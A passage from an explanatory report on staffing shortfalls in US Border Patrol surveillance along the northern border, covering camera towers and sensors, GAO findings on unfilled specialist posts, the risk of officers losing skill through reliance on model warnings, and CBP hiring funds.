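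Between 2019 and 2024 the Border Patrol added 28 camera towers and 1,450 ground sensors along this border, while the number of agents there fell by about 6 percent. Only a few of the towers are autonomous, so most of the feeds already need someone to watch them. If an autonomous tower's model became unreliable, its feed would need a person too. If the tower failed completely, a patrol would replace it, but only 78 percent of agent posts were filled.

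These figures show that the Border Patrol was short of people to watch its screens even on ordinary days. They don't show how well the staff would perform in an attack, when a sector could move people to the screens for a night, as Border Force did with its desks. GAO also counted posts and did not measure skills. Officers who rely on a model's warnings for years may get slower at reading images without them, and the agency won't know unless it tests them. It could switch the model off for a quiet shift and count how many trucks the officers clear and how many planted test items they find, though this would cause some delay.

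Low pay is one reason for the empty posts, since other agencies pay more for similar work. The official in charge of workforce planning told GAO that there were no plans to improve recruitment or retention and that the Border Patrol expected these specialists to leave for better careers. GAO recommended a plan to fill the gap, and DHS agreed. One of DHS's ideas is to train processing coordinators, who help handle and transport people in custody, to do the specialists' job. But the northern sectors had filled only 16 of their 30 coordinator posts.

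CBP had not fully carried out the recommendation by 30 June 2026, according to GAO's *Northern Border Security* (2026). Since 2025, Congress has given the agency billions of dollars for hiring and training. CBP says the 2025 law alone will pay for 5,000 more officers at ports of entry, 3,000 Border Patrol agents and 200 air and marine agents. That list does not include the specialists who watch the screens.
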